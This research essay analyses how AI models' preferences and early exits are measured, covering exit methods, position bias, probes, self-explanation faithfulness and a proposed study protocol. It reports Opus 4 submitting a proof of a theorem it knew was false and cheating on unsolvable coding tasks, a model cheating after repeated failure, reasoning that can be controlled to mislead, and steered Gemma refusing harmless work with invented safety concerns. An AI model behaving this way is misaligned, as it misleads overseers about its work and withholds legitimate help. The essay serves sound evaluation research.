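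Both controls can be adapted for agents. A harness can open each letter automatically, as the experimenters made the pellets freely available, to test whether the agent reads more when it doesn't need a tool call. It can also assign the same work without an option to leave, which resembles removing the food from the easy route. An agent that then does the work could have done it before, but one that fails may still have been unwilling.

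### The exit method changes the rate

The exit itself can also cause errors. Ensign and colleagues had three open-weight models (Qwen2.5-7B, Gemma-2-2B and GLM-4-32B) respond to every user message in real conversations from the WildChat and ShareGPT collections. They counted a conversation if the model chose to leave at any point, and the resulting rates ranged from 0.28% to 32%.

None of the exits worked. The instructions told the models that choosing to leave would not affect the current conversation, so these choices were closer to stated preferences than a real exit would be. The three methods also required different skills:

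- To use the exit tool, a model had to know how to call tools and remember one described before the conversation began. A weak model could stay because it had forgotten the tool.
- To use the text method, a model had to write SWITCHCONVERSATION. This didn't require tool calls, but the model still had to remember an unusual instruction. Some models changed the capitalization, so the researchers accepted any mixture of capitals and small letters.
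- To answer the inserted question, a model had to recognize that the question wasn't part of the conversation and reply with one of two symbols. It had nothing to remember, but a weak model could leave by accident.

Of the 8,319 WildChat cases in which Qwen favoured leaving, 1,852 (22%) were false exits. Qwen sometimes treated the question as another text to translate when the user had been asking for translations, or as the missing document when the user had asked for a summary but forgotten to attach the document.

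Asking Qwen to confirm that it wanted to leave caught only three of these false exits. When Qwen could reason before confirming, the check caught 166, or only 9%. A confirmation step can miss most false exits because the agent may misunderstand the second question for the same reason it misunderstood the first. A separate program that examined the preceding messages identified false exits well enough for the analysis.

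The researchers also found that models left more often after replies written by GPT-3.5 Turbo or GPT-4 than after their own, in some cases about four times as often. They couldn't fully explain this. The adjusted estimate of 0.06% to 7% is rough. The 22% comes from one model answering the inserted question. The factor of four, which adjusts for the other models' replies in the real conversations, is the top of a range they measured on short synthetic prompts.

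The order of the options had an even larger effect on one small model, Hermes 3 3B. On 59 neutral prompts, it chose to leave 59% of the time when that option came first and 11% when it came second. The average, 35%, is far from both results. A standard correction wouldn't work across models or even across topics, because Claude 3.5 Haiku favoured the first position on some prompts and the second on others. Researchers need to test both orders and report both results.

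On BailBench, a set of 1,630 synthetic prompts, Ensign and colleagues put replies that ignored the requested format in a separate category, together with replies that a safety filter had blocked. Suppose a model gives 10 answers to leave, 60 to stay and 30 that are unreadable. Its rate of leaving could be anywhere from 10% to 40%. The rate among readable answers is 14%, which is correct only if the unreadable ones would have split the same way.

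Even a harmless tool can serve as an exit. As a control, the researchers gave Qwen a tool that only produced a random word, and Qwen used it to avoid answering awkward requests. In another test, Qwen called the exit tool 13 times, concluded that the attempts had failed, and wrote the story the user had asked for. The repeated calls may reflect a persistent preference for leaving, or Qwen may have been stuck in a loop.

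The method of leaving also affected which conversations models left, whereas changes in wording mostly affected how often they left. Leaving the same situations with all three methods (tool, text and question) is therefore much better evidence of a preference than a high rate of leaving with just one.

Whether the prompt mentions leaving also matters. *Check Yourself Before You Wreck Yourself* (2025) tested 12 models with three prompts. The first didn't mention quitting, the second said the agent could quit whenever it wanted, and the third told it to quit if it encountered ambiguity or risk. The second is the best template for a free-time study, because exits under the third may show only that the agent follows instructions.

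### Testing the method on a known preference

A preference test is easier to trust if it can recover a preference that researchers have deliberately put into a model. Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, did this for attitudes to financial risk. Their models chose between investments with different expected returns μ and standard deviations σ, both in percent. They assumed that a model values an investment at

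V = μ − β(μ² + σ²)

where a higher β means a stronger dislike of risk. They trained one copy of Llama 3.1 8B towards β = 0.0001 and another towards β = 0.0045. Given a choice between a return of 10% with a standard deviation of 40% and a return of 6% with a standard deviation of 10%, the first copy should favour the first investment and the second copy the second.

On choices that the models hadn't seen in training, the test gave estimates of 0.000087, which is 13% too low, and 0.00456, which is about 1% too high. It therefore clearly distinguished the two trained preferences. But this was a favourable case, because the training adjusted the same scores for answers A and B that the test later measured, and each answer was a single token, so no tool problems could arise.

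Without this training, Llama 3.1 8B may have no stable preference to find. In *The Quine Test*, Babu, Yamshchikov and Shpilman (2026) asked it to choose one statement from each pair of short statements on subjects such as ethics and culture. It nearly always answered in the right format, but 78% of the time its choice changed when the options were reordered. They excluded it because their entry checks required valid answers, consistent choices in both orders and a clear lean one way. Buchanan and Foster's two trained copies scored above 0.98 out of 1 on a test of whether they treated identical options alike.

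Babu and colleagues also used known preferences to check their method. They tested whether a model could describe itself well enough for another model to reproduce its choices, and ordinary self-descriptions didn't help. But when they first gave the model being described a written policy of about 150 words, its self-description conveyed the assigned preferences almost as well as the policy itself. The other models could evidently follow such a description, so the failure of ordinary ones is more informative.

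When a model has no assigned preferences, researchers have no known answer to compare its answers with. Alexander and Kling (2026), in *Validity Without Ground Truth*, suggest borrowing tests from economists who ask people what a public good, such as cleaner water, is worth to them. Sensible answers should follow patterns such as lower demand at higher prices. A model that passes these tests is coherent, but its answers may still be wrong. For early exits, a similar check is whether the agent leaves less often when continuing offers something it has chosen before.

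None of these studies tested a measure of stopping. To test one, researchers could train one copy of a model to stop after its first finished piece of work and another to use all its turns, then run both with good and bad tools. A sound measure should distinguish the copies with either set of tools.

### A protocol for a free-time study

This design extends the free-time experiment by Wang and colleagues. Llama 3.1 8B, DeepSeek V3 and one capable model first take a competence test with assigned tasks, then do the free-time sessions. The turn cap rises from 10 to 50 so that fewer sessions reach it.

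| Condition | What changes |
|---|---|
| 1. Original | Nothing apart from the higher cap |
| 2. Repaired tools | The harness corrects missing brackets, returns a working example with each error, and doesn't end the session after a reply without a tool call |
| 3. Plain information | Every turn shows the number of turns left and says that nobody has set a task or will reply, and that the agent may continue or stop |
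| 4. Both | Conditions 2 and 3 together |
| 5. Liked material | Condition 4, with a folder of articles on subjects the model often picked in earlier forced choices |
| 6. Disliked material | Condition 4, with an equally long folder on subjects it rarely picked |
| 7. Borrowed faults | The capable model gets condition 1 with errors on the same turns as in Llama's original sessions |

The main comparisons for each model are between condition 1 and each of conditions 2, 3 and 4, and between conditions 5 and 6. Dividing the usual 5% threshold for significance by these four comparisons gives 1.25% for each. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in early exits from 60% to 40%, the study needs about

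11.2 × (0.6 × 0.4 + 0.4 × 0.6) / 0.2² ≈ 134

sessions per condition. With 150, the total is 2,850 sessions. With Wang and colleagues' 20 sessions per model, the fall would have to be about 46 percentage points to be equally detectable. The harness should run the conditions in random order rather than in batches, because a change in the provider's service could otherwise look like an effect of the experiment.

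Whenever an agent exits, the harness saves the conversation and container, then makes two copies. One copy receives a neutral offer to continue or stop, with the order of the two options varied between sessions. The other receives only an automatic notice. The original session stays closed, so the offers can't affect its recorded length.

The log should keep every raw reply and tool result, the reason each reply ended, every correction by the harness, the exact model version and the files at the time of exit. Two people who don't know which condition each session was run in should classify the exits in a random sample. The harness's corrections should be counted separately, since a session that appears error-free in condition 2 may contain twenty malformed calls that the harness corrected.

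Suppose Llama leaves early in 80% of its original sessions. The main explanations then predict different results:

- If it prefers to stop, about 80% of sessions should still end early in condition 4, and it should decline most offers to resume. More early exits with disliked material than with liked material would strengthen this reading and show that the preference depends on the activity.
- If faults block it, repaired tools alone should greatly reduce early exits. In the original condition, it should accept offers to resume and then make the same errors.
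- If it has a false belief about its situation, plain information should reduce early exits even without repaired tools.
- If it gives up after failures, repaired tools should again reduce early exits, but the original exits should cluster after errors and it should decline to resume unless the harness says that the tools now work.

A mixture of inability and choice is more likely. If early exits fell from 80% to 65% with plain information, to 45% with repaired tools and to 30% with both, the 30% would be the best estimate of how often Llama chooses to stop within 50 turns. That estimate would be too high if some faults remained, or if the reminder that it may stop encouraged it to leave. If exits stayed at 80% in every condition, whatever the material, Llama would have a stable disposition to stop, but we would learn little about which activities it likes.

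## Is giving up after failure a choice, and can the agent tell us?

Repairing an agent's tools usually stops it from giving up after failures, but this doesn't settle whether giving up is a choice. An agent that gives up could have tried again, unlike one that is blocked. The clearest cases are chats recorded by Ensign and colleagues in which Qwen2.5-7B lost confidence in its accuracy and left after a user correctly pointed out a mistake.

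Nothing had broken in these conversations, and Qwen was right that it had made a mistake, so the exits were neither blocked nor obviously mistaken. They don't fit the definition of a chosen stop very well either, because a model that knew the right answer would not have made the mistake that led Qwen to leave.

### A decision at poor odds

One argument is that Qwen showed a preference, because it could have stayed but left, and gave a reason that made sense in the situation. The opposing argument is that the exit shows only how little Qwen knew, since a better-informed Qwen would have stayed.

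The second argument would also rule out ordinary preferences. Someone who can't swim may prefer to stay on the beach, and that is still a preference even if swimming lessons might change it. The first argument is sound as long as we describe the preference correctly. Qwen preferred leaving over probably giving another wrong answer. It may also have preferred giving a right answer over leaving, but we can't tell from its exit.

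A simple model shows when giving up is informative. Suppose an agent tries again whenever

p × V > c

where p is the chance of success it expects, V is the value it places on success, and c is the cost of an attempt. For a keen agent, saving a reply to a letter is worth 10, and for a lukewarm agent it is worth 2. Each attempt costs 1. The keen agent keeps trying as long as it expects more than a 10% chance of success, while the lukewarm agent needs more than 50%.

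Now the save command fails three times in a row. An agent that began with no idea how reliable the command was should expect about a 20% chance of success on the next attempt. This follows from a standard rule that adds one to the number of successes and divides by the number of attempts plus two. At those odds, the keen agent tries again and the lukewarm one quits. Both would continue if they learned from the harness that the command now works 95% of the time, and both would quit if they learned that it can never work. Giving up therefore distinguishes the two agents only at intermediate odds.

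Even then, it gives only the ratio of c to V. An agent that quits early may care little about letters or may strongly dislike failed attempts. Comparing activities helps distinguish the two. If the same agent retries a failed command with a 20% chance of success when saving a poem but not when saving a reply, it probably values the poem more.

The agent may also misjudge its odds of success. If the command fails at random half the time, three failures are bad luck and the next attempt still has a 50% chance. If the agent keeps leaving out the same bracket, the chance is close to zero until it changes something. An agent that quits because it mistakes the first situation for the second has both given up and made a mistaken stop.

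An agent that avoids hard tasks from the start is harder to recognize than one that quits after failing. Suppose it always picks spelling corrections over programming. Its log contains no errors, its tools work, and it may be right about its own abilities, so it passes every check for a chosen stop. But it may avoid programming for the same reason another agent quits after three failed commands, because it expects to fail. If so, more skill would change the behaviour of both. If one has a preference for avoiding likely failure, so does the other, and neither has shown that it would dislike programming that went well. The failed commands leave evidence in the log, but to find out why the first agent avoids programming, an evaluator has to assign it programming tasks.

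### Do models prefer easier tasks?

Anthropic has tested whether several of its models prefer easier or harder tasks, and published the results in system cards, the reports that accompany new models. In 2025, it gave Claude Opus 4 pairs of options and had it complete whichever it preferred. The options were tasks labelled easy, medium or hard, and opt-outs such as "Do nothing". Anthropic converted the choices into Elo ratings, as used in chess, and found that Opus 4 weakly preferred easier tasks.

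That preference would poorly predict when Opus 4 leaves, because about 90% of the tasks with a positive or neutral impact rated above opting out. If a third of those tasks were hard, at most 30% of the hard ones could have rated below opting out, so Opus 4 would have chosen most of them over doing nothing.

The preference later reversed in at least one model. Claude Mythos Preview, from April 2026, was given pairs of tasks drawn from a set of 3,600 and chose one from each pair. According to *Task Preferences*, a summary of that part of its system card, the model's choices correlated more strongly with difficulty than those of any other model tested. It was also the first to show a statistically significant preference for tasks involving a lot of autonomous exploration.

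Later cards show no obvious sign of another reversal. Anthropic judged the welfare of Mythos 5.1, released in September, to be broadly similar to that of earlier models. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, writes that the welfare assessment in November's card "contained few surprises". Neither statement is specifically about difficulty.

Different expectations of success could explain the reversal even if the models have the same values. Suppose two models both value success at 5 on an easy task and 8 on a hard one. If the weaker model expects to succeed 95% of the time on the easy task and 50% on the hard one, the tasks are worth 4.75 and 4 to it, so it picks the easy one. If the stronger model expects 99% and 90%, they are worth 4.95 and 7.2, so it picks the hard one.

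Some evidence suggests that success itself affects how Claude models respond. Anthropic screened 250,000 early conversations with Opus 4 and found signs of apparent distress in 1,382. Technical failure was a common cause, often combined with user frustration, while successful troubleshooting often led to apparent satisfaction. The only published category about repeatedly failed technical analysis covers just 3.33% of the 1,382 conversations, or about 46. Anthropic says it is unclear whether such expressions are connected to experience. Still, a model that responds this way to success and failure could avoid hard tasks without having any attitude towards difficulty.

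Wang and colleagues let models choose between a short and a long version of the same task. The models chose the short version more often for tedious tasks, such as sorting, than for creative ones, such as writing metaphors. This may show that they dislike tedium, but they may also be avoiding mistakes, since sorting a longer list adds chances for error and writing more metaphors hardly does.

An evaluator could separate difficulty from expected success by assigning the model every task several times, then letting it choose between hard and easy tasks on which it succeeds equally often. The evaluator should also ask the model to predict its chances, because its choices depend on what it expects. If the model's preference between hard and easy tasks disappears when success rates match, expected success probably explains it. The distinction becomes strange for tasks the model always completes,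 since these are hard only for people or other models.

### What agents write about their exits

Suppose two agents each fail three times to save a reply and then call "done". If the save command had worked, the first agent would have continued and the second would have stopped anyway. Their actions are identical, so an evaluator who can't rerun the sessions might look at what the agents wrote.

Qwen's explanations show the risks. It wrote in one that leaving kept the user from relying on inaccurate information, and in another that leaving allowed it to correct misunderstandings "at the earliest possible moment", although it can't correct anything after leaving. Both explanations call the exit "helpful", which may echo the wording of the question. Qwen also wrote that it wasn't interested in interacting with other users, but Ensign and colleagues didn't consistently get this answer when they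 resampled from the same conversation. Qwen's loss of confidence fits what had just happened, but its stated lack of interest in other users is much weaker evidence.

An evaluator can test such explanations by changing one detail of the situation. *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) calls an explanation faithful if it mentions the change when the change affected the decision, and leaves it out when it didn't. In one example, a model judges that Jordan was generous to stay late and finish a colleague's report. If the model changes its answer when Jordan stays late "secretly", its new explanation should mention the secrecy. For early exits, the evaluator could replace the three errors with successful saves. If the agent then continues, the errors mattered, and its original explanation should have mentioned them.

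Once evaluators have run this test, they no longer need the agent's explanation for that session. But an agent whose explanations have passed many such tests is easier to trust in sessions that are too expensive to repeat.

*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) tested 18 models and found that their explanations helped an observer predict what they would do on related questions. These explanations helped more than those written by other models that had given the same answer, even when the other models were stronger. This suggests that models have some access to their own reasons. According to *Introspective Coupling* (2026), whether an outside model could do as well is still a central question in this research.

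But a model can acquire a habit before it can describe it. *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (2026) trained models on a decision task and then asked them, in a separate conversation, how they made their decisions. Accurate reports emerged much later in training than the behaviour. At one late checkpoint, the correlation between choices and reports reached 0.83, even though the training never covered self-reports. An agent could likewise learn to stop after errors without being able to report it.

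Reports about failure are especially sensitive to wording. In *LLM Self-Explanations Fail Semantic Invariance*, Szeider (2026) gave four frontier models a submission task that rejected every attempt with a new error. With each tool call, the agent had to describe its state and rate it from 1 (at ease) to 7 (maximum distress). One tool was described as returning the agent to a neutral state but changed nothing about the task. After agents used it, their ratings fell by 1.17 points on average. In one case, Claude Opus 4.5 went from "frustrated" (5) to "cautiously optimistic" (3).

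A neutral tool for checking the system's status left the ratings of Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.1 almost unchanged. The relief tool's description alone produced the effect, which persisted in two of the four models even with a prompt to ignore such language. Szeider notes that the ratings could still be accurate if the description altered some internal state. But they didn't follow the odds of success, which an evaluator needs to know when an agent gives up. A tool called "take a break" might similarly lead agents to attribute their exits to tiredness.

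Reasoning written before the exit has an advantage over an explanation requested afterwards, because the evaluator hasn't yet asked a question that could suggest an answer. Asking for an explanation along with the decision can even change the decision, as *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) points out. Reasoning can also contain what the final reply leaves out. During training, Anthropic accidentally asked Opus 4 to prove this false inequality:

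6(xy + yz + zx) ≤ (x + y + z)(x + y + z + √(3(x² + y² + z²)))

In its reasoning, the model found that the theorem fails when x, y and z are all −1, which makes the left side 18 and the right side 0. It wrote that it was "absolutely certain the theorem is false", then handed in a plausible-looking proof without mentioning that the theorem was false. To someone who saw only the reply, the proof would look like an honest attempt that failed.

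Opus 4 also wrote that it "should just do what the user asked", so the instructions may have discouraged it from giving up openly. In a separate test with unsolvable coding tasks, Opus 4 cheated in 51% of runs. When the prompt forbade the usual trick and asked the model to say if the task was unreasonable, the rate fell to 19%. The same prompt made no real difference to Claude Sonnet 3.7, which cheated in 78% of runs without it and 80% with it.

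An agent's written reasoning isn't a fully reliable record either. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 is among its most capable models at controlling what it writes in its reasoning. An agent can also stop deliberately and present itself as unable to continue.

A label from another model, like those Wang and colleagues used, is less helpful when the two agents behave identically. If they also wrote the same words, the labeller would have no basis for telling them apart. The labeller is more useful for checking facts, such as whether the save command really failed or whether an agent that claimed to have finished had left letters unanswered.

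### Reading preferences inside the model

If both the actions and the words match, the remaining differences are inside the model. Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, looked for preferences there. They had Gemma-3-27B and Qwen-3.5-122B choose between pairs of tasks, and used the choices to give each task a score. They then fitted a linear probe, a formula that estimates the score from the model's internal activity:

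estimated score = w · x + b

Here x is a list of numbers that the model computes at the end of the task prompt, and w and b are fitted to the data. The probe's estimates correlated with the scores at 0.87 for Gemma and 0.94 for Qwen on tasks that weren't used to fit it.

The researchers also changed Gemma's activity directly, adding w for one task and subtracting it for the other. The chance that Gemma chose a task rose from about 1% with the strongest push against it to 99% with the strongest push towards it. A random direction had no effect. The method didn't work on Qwen, so although the probe could predict Qwen's choices, the researchers couldn't show that what it measured caused them.

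Gemma turned down work when pushed far enough in either direction. In the negative direction, it refused harmless requests and invented safety concerns, while in the positive direction it refused work as beneath it. Its stated willingness went from 0 to 12 on a scale meant to end at 10. A log that recorded only whether Gemma did the work could show the same result for both. These are a few examples of artificially induced behaviour, but they show that similar refusals can come from opposite internal states.

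An evaluator could read the probe for both agents that called "done", before the first save and again after each error. If the second agent disliked letters from the start, its score should be low before anything goes wrong. The first agent's score should start higher and fall as the errors accumulate. Gilg and colleagues studied choices between tasks, so using a probe this way would need its own tests.

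The main difficulty is that the probe learns from choices, and a model may choose a task because it expects to succeed. A falling score could therefore mean that the agent likes the letters less or that it expects the next save to fail. The probe, though trained only on task choices, also distinguished true statements from false ones, so an error message might lower the score just because something is wrong. One remedy would be to train a second probe to predict the model's success rate, then check whether the preference score still differs between tasks with the same predicted success.

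The score also depends on the role the model is playing. When a prompt gave Gemma an evil character, the probe rated harmful tasks above harmless ones. An agent prompted to act as a diligent assistant may therefore score differently from the same model when it has no assigned task.

Other probes look for patterns associated with emotions. Vellum's *Everything You Need to Know About Claude Mythos* reports that a reading for "desperation" rose in Mythos Preview as it repeatedly failed a task, then dropped sharply when it found a way to cheat. Vellum compares this to stress in people, but the reading shows only that an internal pattern associated with the word followed the failures. It could help identify an agent that had registered its failures without mentioning them. But both agents in the example failed three times, so the reading might rise in both, even the one that was going to leave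 anyway.

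## Do preferences grow with capability, or only the ability to act on them?

Wang and colleagues conclude that more capable models have stronger and more consistent preferences. This is the claim of theirs most likely to confuse preference with competence, because a model that misreads its options or picks carelessly also appears to have weak and inconsistent preferences. Most of the evidence comes from their three forced-choice experiments rather than from the free-time sessions, where capable models were more active.

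Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) had already found a similar result for stated preferences in *Utility Engineering*. They asked 23 models to choose between pairs of imagined events, such as receiving a kayak or global poverty falling by 10%. More capable models chose more decisively and had fewer cycles, the circular preferences that leave a model open to exploitation. In the largest models, cycles made up less than 1% of the sampled cases. Wang and colleagues tested whether the same holds when a model's choice has consequences for it.

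### Three choices between two tasks

In the first experiment, models chose between a short version of a task and a long version with exactly twice as many items. Three kinds of task were tedious (converting temperatures, writing Roman numerals and sorting words alphabetically) and three were creative (writing crossword clues, metaphors and joke expansions of acronyms). Most pairs ranged from 5 and 10 items to 80 and 160. Twenty metaphors take far more text than twenty temperatures, so the researchers compared tasks that needed similar amounts of text. They measured tedium aversion as the rate of choosing the short version for tedious tasks minus the rate for creative ones. A model that picks the short version 70% of the time for tedious tasks and 45% for creative ones has a gap of 0.25.

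The second experiment consisted of 900 choices between two questions, most of them from Quora. The third consisted of 720 choices between two jobs from GDPval, an OpenAI benchmark of tasks from real occupations. The model started on the job it had picked, and the researchers cut it off without warning after 300 tokens.

| Experiment | Measure | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| Short or long task | Tedium gap, nine models that always reason | 0.83 |
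| Short or long task | Tedium gap, nine models without reasoning | 0.58 (not significant) |
| Question against question | Frequency of cycles | −0.67 |
| Question against question | Strength of preference | 0.51 |
| Job against job | Frequency of cycles | −0.41 to −0.63, depending on the measure of capability |
| Job against job | Strength of preference | 0.55 |

Strength here is the average distance between 50% and the estimated chance that a model picks one option over another. The range for job cycles comes from the six alternative measures of capability, because Wang and colleagues show the result for the Intelligence Index only in a plot.

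The models had largely similar preferences among questions. Apart from the "leisure" questions, they preferred explaining concepts and troubleshooting, and they avoided ethical judgements, product recommendations and questions whose honest answer would be unwelcome. Their preferences among jobs varied more, though professional, scientific and technical work generally ranked highest and real estate lowest.

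### What a forced choice still demands

A forced choice requires much less competence than a free-time session. The model writes A or B on the first line of a single reply. It doesn't have to operate tools, find an exit, or keep track of earlier turns. Since it chooses before it starts work, a failure during the work can't change the choice.

A model choosing between two options still has to read both, which can be long when they are jobs, and base its answer on what they say. If its preference depends on how well it would do at each, it also has to judge that. A model that is bad at any of this will seem to have weaker preferences than it does.

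Suppose a model has a fixed ranking of all the questions but picks the wrong one in a share e of comparisons, at random. Among any three questions, a cycle appears if exactly the right combination of choices goes wrong, and the chance of that is

(1 − e)² × e + e² × (1 − e) = e(1 − e)

When a model's error rate on comparisons rises from 5% to 30%, the share of triplets that form cycles rises from about 5% to 21%. Preference strength falls from 0.45 to 0.20, because the model picks the option it prefers 70% of the time instead of 95%. Two models with identical rankings would therefore reproduce both of Wang and colleagues' trends if the more capable one made fewer errors.

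### Picking whatever comes first

Several models showed a position bias, which is one source of such errors. Given two jobs it preferred equally, Llama 3.3 70B had odds of 257 to 1 of picking the one listed first. Claude Sonnet 4.5 strongly favoured the second job. Llama 3.1 8B slightly favoured the second option when choosing between questions, but heavily favoured the first when choosing between jobs. On jobs, the average bias was equivalent to odds of about 11 to 1 in models without reasoning and 1.8 to 1 in models with it. Wang and colleagues suggest that reasoning lets a model consider both options more fully.

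The researchers randomized the order of the options, so a model that always picks the first one is effectively choosing at random and will produce cycles in a quarter of triplets, whatever it prefers. When they excluded the models with the strongest biases, the trend in cycles on questions weakened slightly, to −0.60 among the remaining 14 models. On jobs, it weakened to −0.25 among 13 models and was no longer significant.

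The trend on jobs could still be real. With 13 models, a measured correlation of −0.25 is compatible with a true correlation from about −0.7 to 0.35, a range that includes the values for the full set. Five of the seven excluded models were among the eight least capable, so excluding them could have removed part of a real effect. But the result for jobs depends on models that often answered by position, and Wang and colleagues acknowledge that those models may have inflated it.

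They nevertheless prefer the results for the full set, because choices that form cycles are "incoherent either way", whether the cause is position bias or inconsistent values. This is right for some purposes. An attacker who knows that a model favours the first option can lead it through a cycle of bad trades by ordering the offers, whether or not the model's values are consistent.

The argument is much weaker as support for the claim that preferences become more coherent with capability. Suppose a model chooses by the position of the options in 60% of comparisons and follows a fixed ranking in the rest. Its ranking is coherent, but its answers reflect that ranking poorly. Treating the cycles in its answers as incoherent preferences is like treating an agent's exits after a broken save command as a wish to stop. Wang and colleagues also correct for position bias when they measure the strength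 of preferences, but count it as part of the preferences when they measure coherence.

Mazeika and colleagues offer a third interpretation, that models express indifference by picking the same position each time when the format doesn't let them say they are indifferent. GPT-4o picked option A in both orders when choosing between $3,000 and a car. At $10,000 it took the money in both orders, and at $1,000 it took the car, so it was evidently reading the options. The researchers showed models each pair in both orders and averaged the results, which turns "always A" into an even split. With this averaging, their estimates predicted other choices better.

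If the biased models in Wang and colleagues' study were indifferent, the decline in position bias would be a real change in preference, since more capable models would care about differences that weaker ones don't. If the biased models couldn't compare two long job descriptions, the change would be in ability. An experimenter could test which explanation is right by pairing a job that a model nearly always picks with one that it nearly always rejects. An indifferent model should stop choosing by position for such a pair, as GPT-4o did, while one that can't compare the descriptions should continue to do so.

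### Do capable models avoid sorting because they expect mistakes?

Models that avoid long lists may just be avoiding mistakes. If a model gets each item right 99% of the time, it has a 45% chance of getting all 80 items on a list right (0.99⁸⁰) and a 20% chance with 160 items.

But the simplest form of this explanation predicts the wrong trend. A model that gets 99.9% of items right has a 92% chance of a perfect short list and an 85% chance of a perfect long one, so it gives up much less by choosing the long one. If capable models are more accurate, they should avoid long lists less, but Wang and colleagues found that they avoid them more. Expected mistakes could still explain the trend if weaker models make more mistakes but are worse at foreseeing them.

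Wang and colleagues don't report accuracy for any of the three tedious tasks, but they describe the answers as "objectively verifiable" and have released the models' responses, so anyone could grade them. If a model avoids long lists partly because it expects to make mistakes, it should avoid them most in the task it gets wrong most often. Some models may have always taken the short list, so an experimenter would have to assign them long ones to measure their accuracy on those. The experimenter could also promise the model that a program will correct any errors, then see whether it still takes the short list.

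Position bias may explain more of the trend than expected mistakes do. The formula for the tedium gap doesn't account for position. A model that always picks the first option will take the short version half the time for both kinds of task, so its gap will be zero even if it has a strong preference against sorting. If a model answers by position three quarters of the time, a true gap of 0.40 shrinks to 0.10. Weak models without reasoning had some of the largest position biases in the other two experiments, so position bias could partly explain their small gaps.

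The best evidence in the study that a preference itself grows with capability comes from the nine models that always reason, though nine is a small sample. Their tedium gap had the strongest correlation with capability, and the more capable ones chose shorter tedious tasks and longer creative tasks. A general decline in careless choices could produce both changes, but most of these models had small position biases, so they showed little sign of choosing carelessly in the first place.

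A model may still like some kinds of work partly because it expects to do them well. Many models have been trained heavily on programming, so a liking for technical jobs could be a liking for jobs they do well. *Do LLMs Have Desires?* describes a study of whether preferences motivate models. In a comment below the post, one of the study's authors suggested that a model's report of how much it likes a task is arguably a prediction of how well it will perform.

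### Trading points against shutdown

Other studies found less orderly preferences. Wang and colleagues note that *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?* (2026), which also compared revealed and stated preferences, found only moderate coherence. Mikaelson, Shiller and Clatterbuck (2025), in *Beyond Mimicry*, found even less. They adapted the points game that Keeling and colleagues had used to test reactions to stipulated pain. In five versions, taking the full 3 points brought a penalty other than pain, such as shutdown, deletion or less computing power, on a scale from 0 to 10. In a sixth, taking 2 points brought free time.

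Of the 48 combinations of eight models and six versions, only five (10.4%) showed what the researchers call meaningful preference coherence, and 26 showed no trade-off. The paper's introduction gives the first figure as 8.3%, which matches a count of only the four combinations in which a model switched sharply at some level of the penalty and excludes the one in which it changed gradually.

These figures rest on a strict test of coherence, which a model passed only if its choices changed with the size of the penalty, either smoothly or in a single switch. Claude Sonnet 4.5 went from one extreme to the other as restrictions on its capabilities became more severe, but the researchers classed this as a weak trade-off because the change was irregular. A model that always takes 3 points, regardless of the penalty, is classed as having no trade-off, even though its choices are perfectly consistent.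 The prompt also told the models that their goal was to maximize points, so a model that ignored the penalties may just have been following instructions.

The results also don't vary consistently with capability. Gemini 2.5 Pro responded to the size of the stimulus in all six versions and the older Gemini 1.5 Pro in none, which fits the idea that preferences grow with capability. But GPT-4o responded in all six and its successor GPT-5 in only three. GPT-5 could read the prompt and write a digit, so differences in training probably matter more here than competence does.

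### Preferences that don't change the work

A model may choose consistently and still work no harder for what it prefers. In *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?*, Slama, Souly and colleagues (2026) asked five frontier models which of 72 potential donation recipients they preferred. To check competence, the researchers had the models rank recipients alphabetically. The models did this almost perfectly, and the alphabetical order was unrelated to their preferences, so an inability to rank doesn't explain the preference rankings.

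All five models then advised users to donate to the recipients they preferred, with correlations between 0.94 and 0.98. They also refused more often to give advice about recipients they liked less. Their preferences had much less effect on the quality of their work. In BoolQ, a reading test, the prompt said that correct answers would lead to a donation. Two models did slightly better for recipients they preferred, one did slightly worse, and two showed no clear difference. Even in the model with the clearest effect, accuracy rose only from 88.9% for the least preferred recipients to 89.5% for the most preferred.

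The researchers also looked for an effect in agents with a command line, Python and web search. They found none, but warn that the test was too small to detect a weak effect. They kept the models' reasoning to a minimum throughout. They leave open whether preferences affect actions more in larger models.

Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested effort more directly. They estimated seven models' preferences among outcomes such as saving 60 giant pandas, and these estimates predicted 94.4% of held-out choices. Each model then wrote essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations for an imaginary competition. In one version of the prompt, winning would bring about an outcome the model ranked high, and in the other, an outcome it ranked low.

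Other models judged the results without knowing which was which, and picked the work done for the preferred outcome 51.2% of the time, no better than chance. When the prompt urged the model to do its best, the judges picked that version 76.8% of the time. The models could therefore produce better work, and the judges could recognize it. Attaching a harmful outcome to success made the work worse, so the models weren't ignoring the outcomes. Zhou and Ackerman didn't test the latest frontier models.

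This is compatible with the forced-choice results, because Wang and colleagues measured which task a model picks, while Zhou and Ackerman kept the task the same and varied the reward. A person may always choose crosswords over sorting and still solve them no better when doing so raises money for charity. But the reward result makes it risky to infer from a model's consistent choices that it will work harder at what it likes or stay with it longer. None of these studies measured whether a model that prefers a subject in a forced choice takes more turns on it when it can leave.

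### Stronger preferences or steadier choices

Even a perfect record of choices leaves an ambiguity. A common model of choice, close to the one Wang and colleagues fitted, gives the chance of choosing A over B as

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−k(u_A − u_B)))

Here u_A and u_B are the values the agent places on the options, and k is its precision, or how reliably it picks the one it values more. A difference in value of 1 with a precision of 2 gives an 88% chance of choosing A, and so does a difference of 2 with a precision of 1. We can estimate only the product of value difference and precision from the choices, so a rise in measured strength could come from the agent caring more or choosing more reliably.

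*Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts, 2026) tries to separate preferences from the ability to act on them by modelling how decisions go wrong. Alongside a model's values, it estimates the model's precision, how far ahead it plans, its tendency to repeat itself, and how often it acts without regard to value. In three games about sharing resources, this approach predicted choices better than assuming optimal planning. Estimates from one game also helped predict choices in the others, while preferences from standard tests did not consistently help.

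For forced choices, a simpler remedy is the alphabetical check from Slama and colleagues. An experimenter could show Llama 3.1 8B the same pairs of questions and ask which comes first in the alphabet. If its alphabetical answers also form cycles, it has trouble with comparisons in general. If it handles the alphabet well but its stated preferences still form cycles, the inconsistency is more likely to lie in its preferences.

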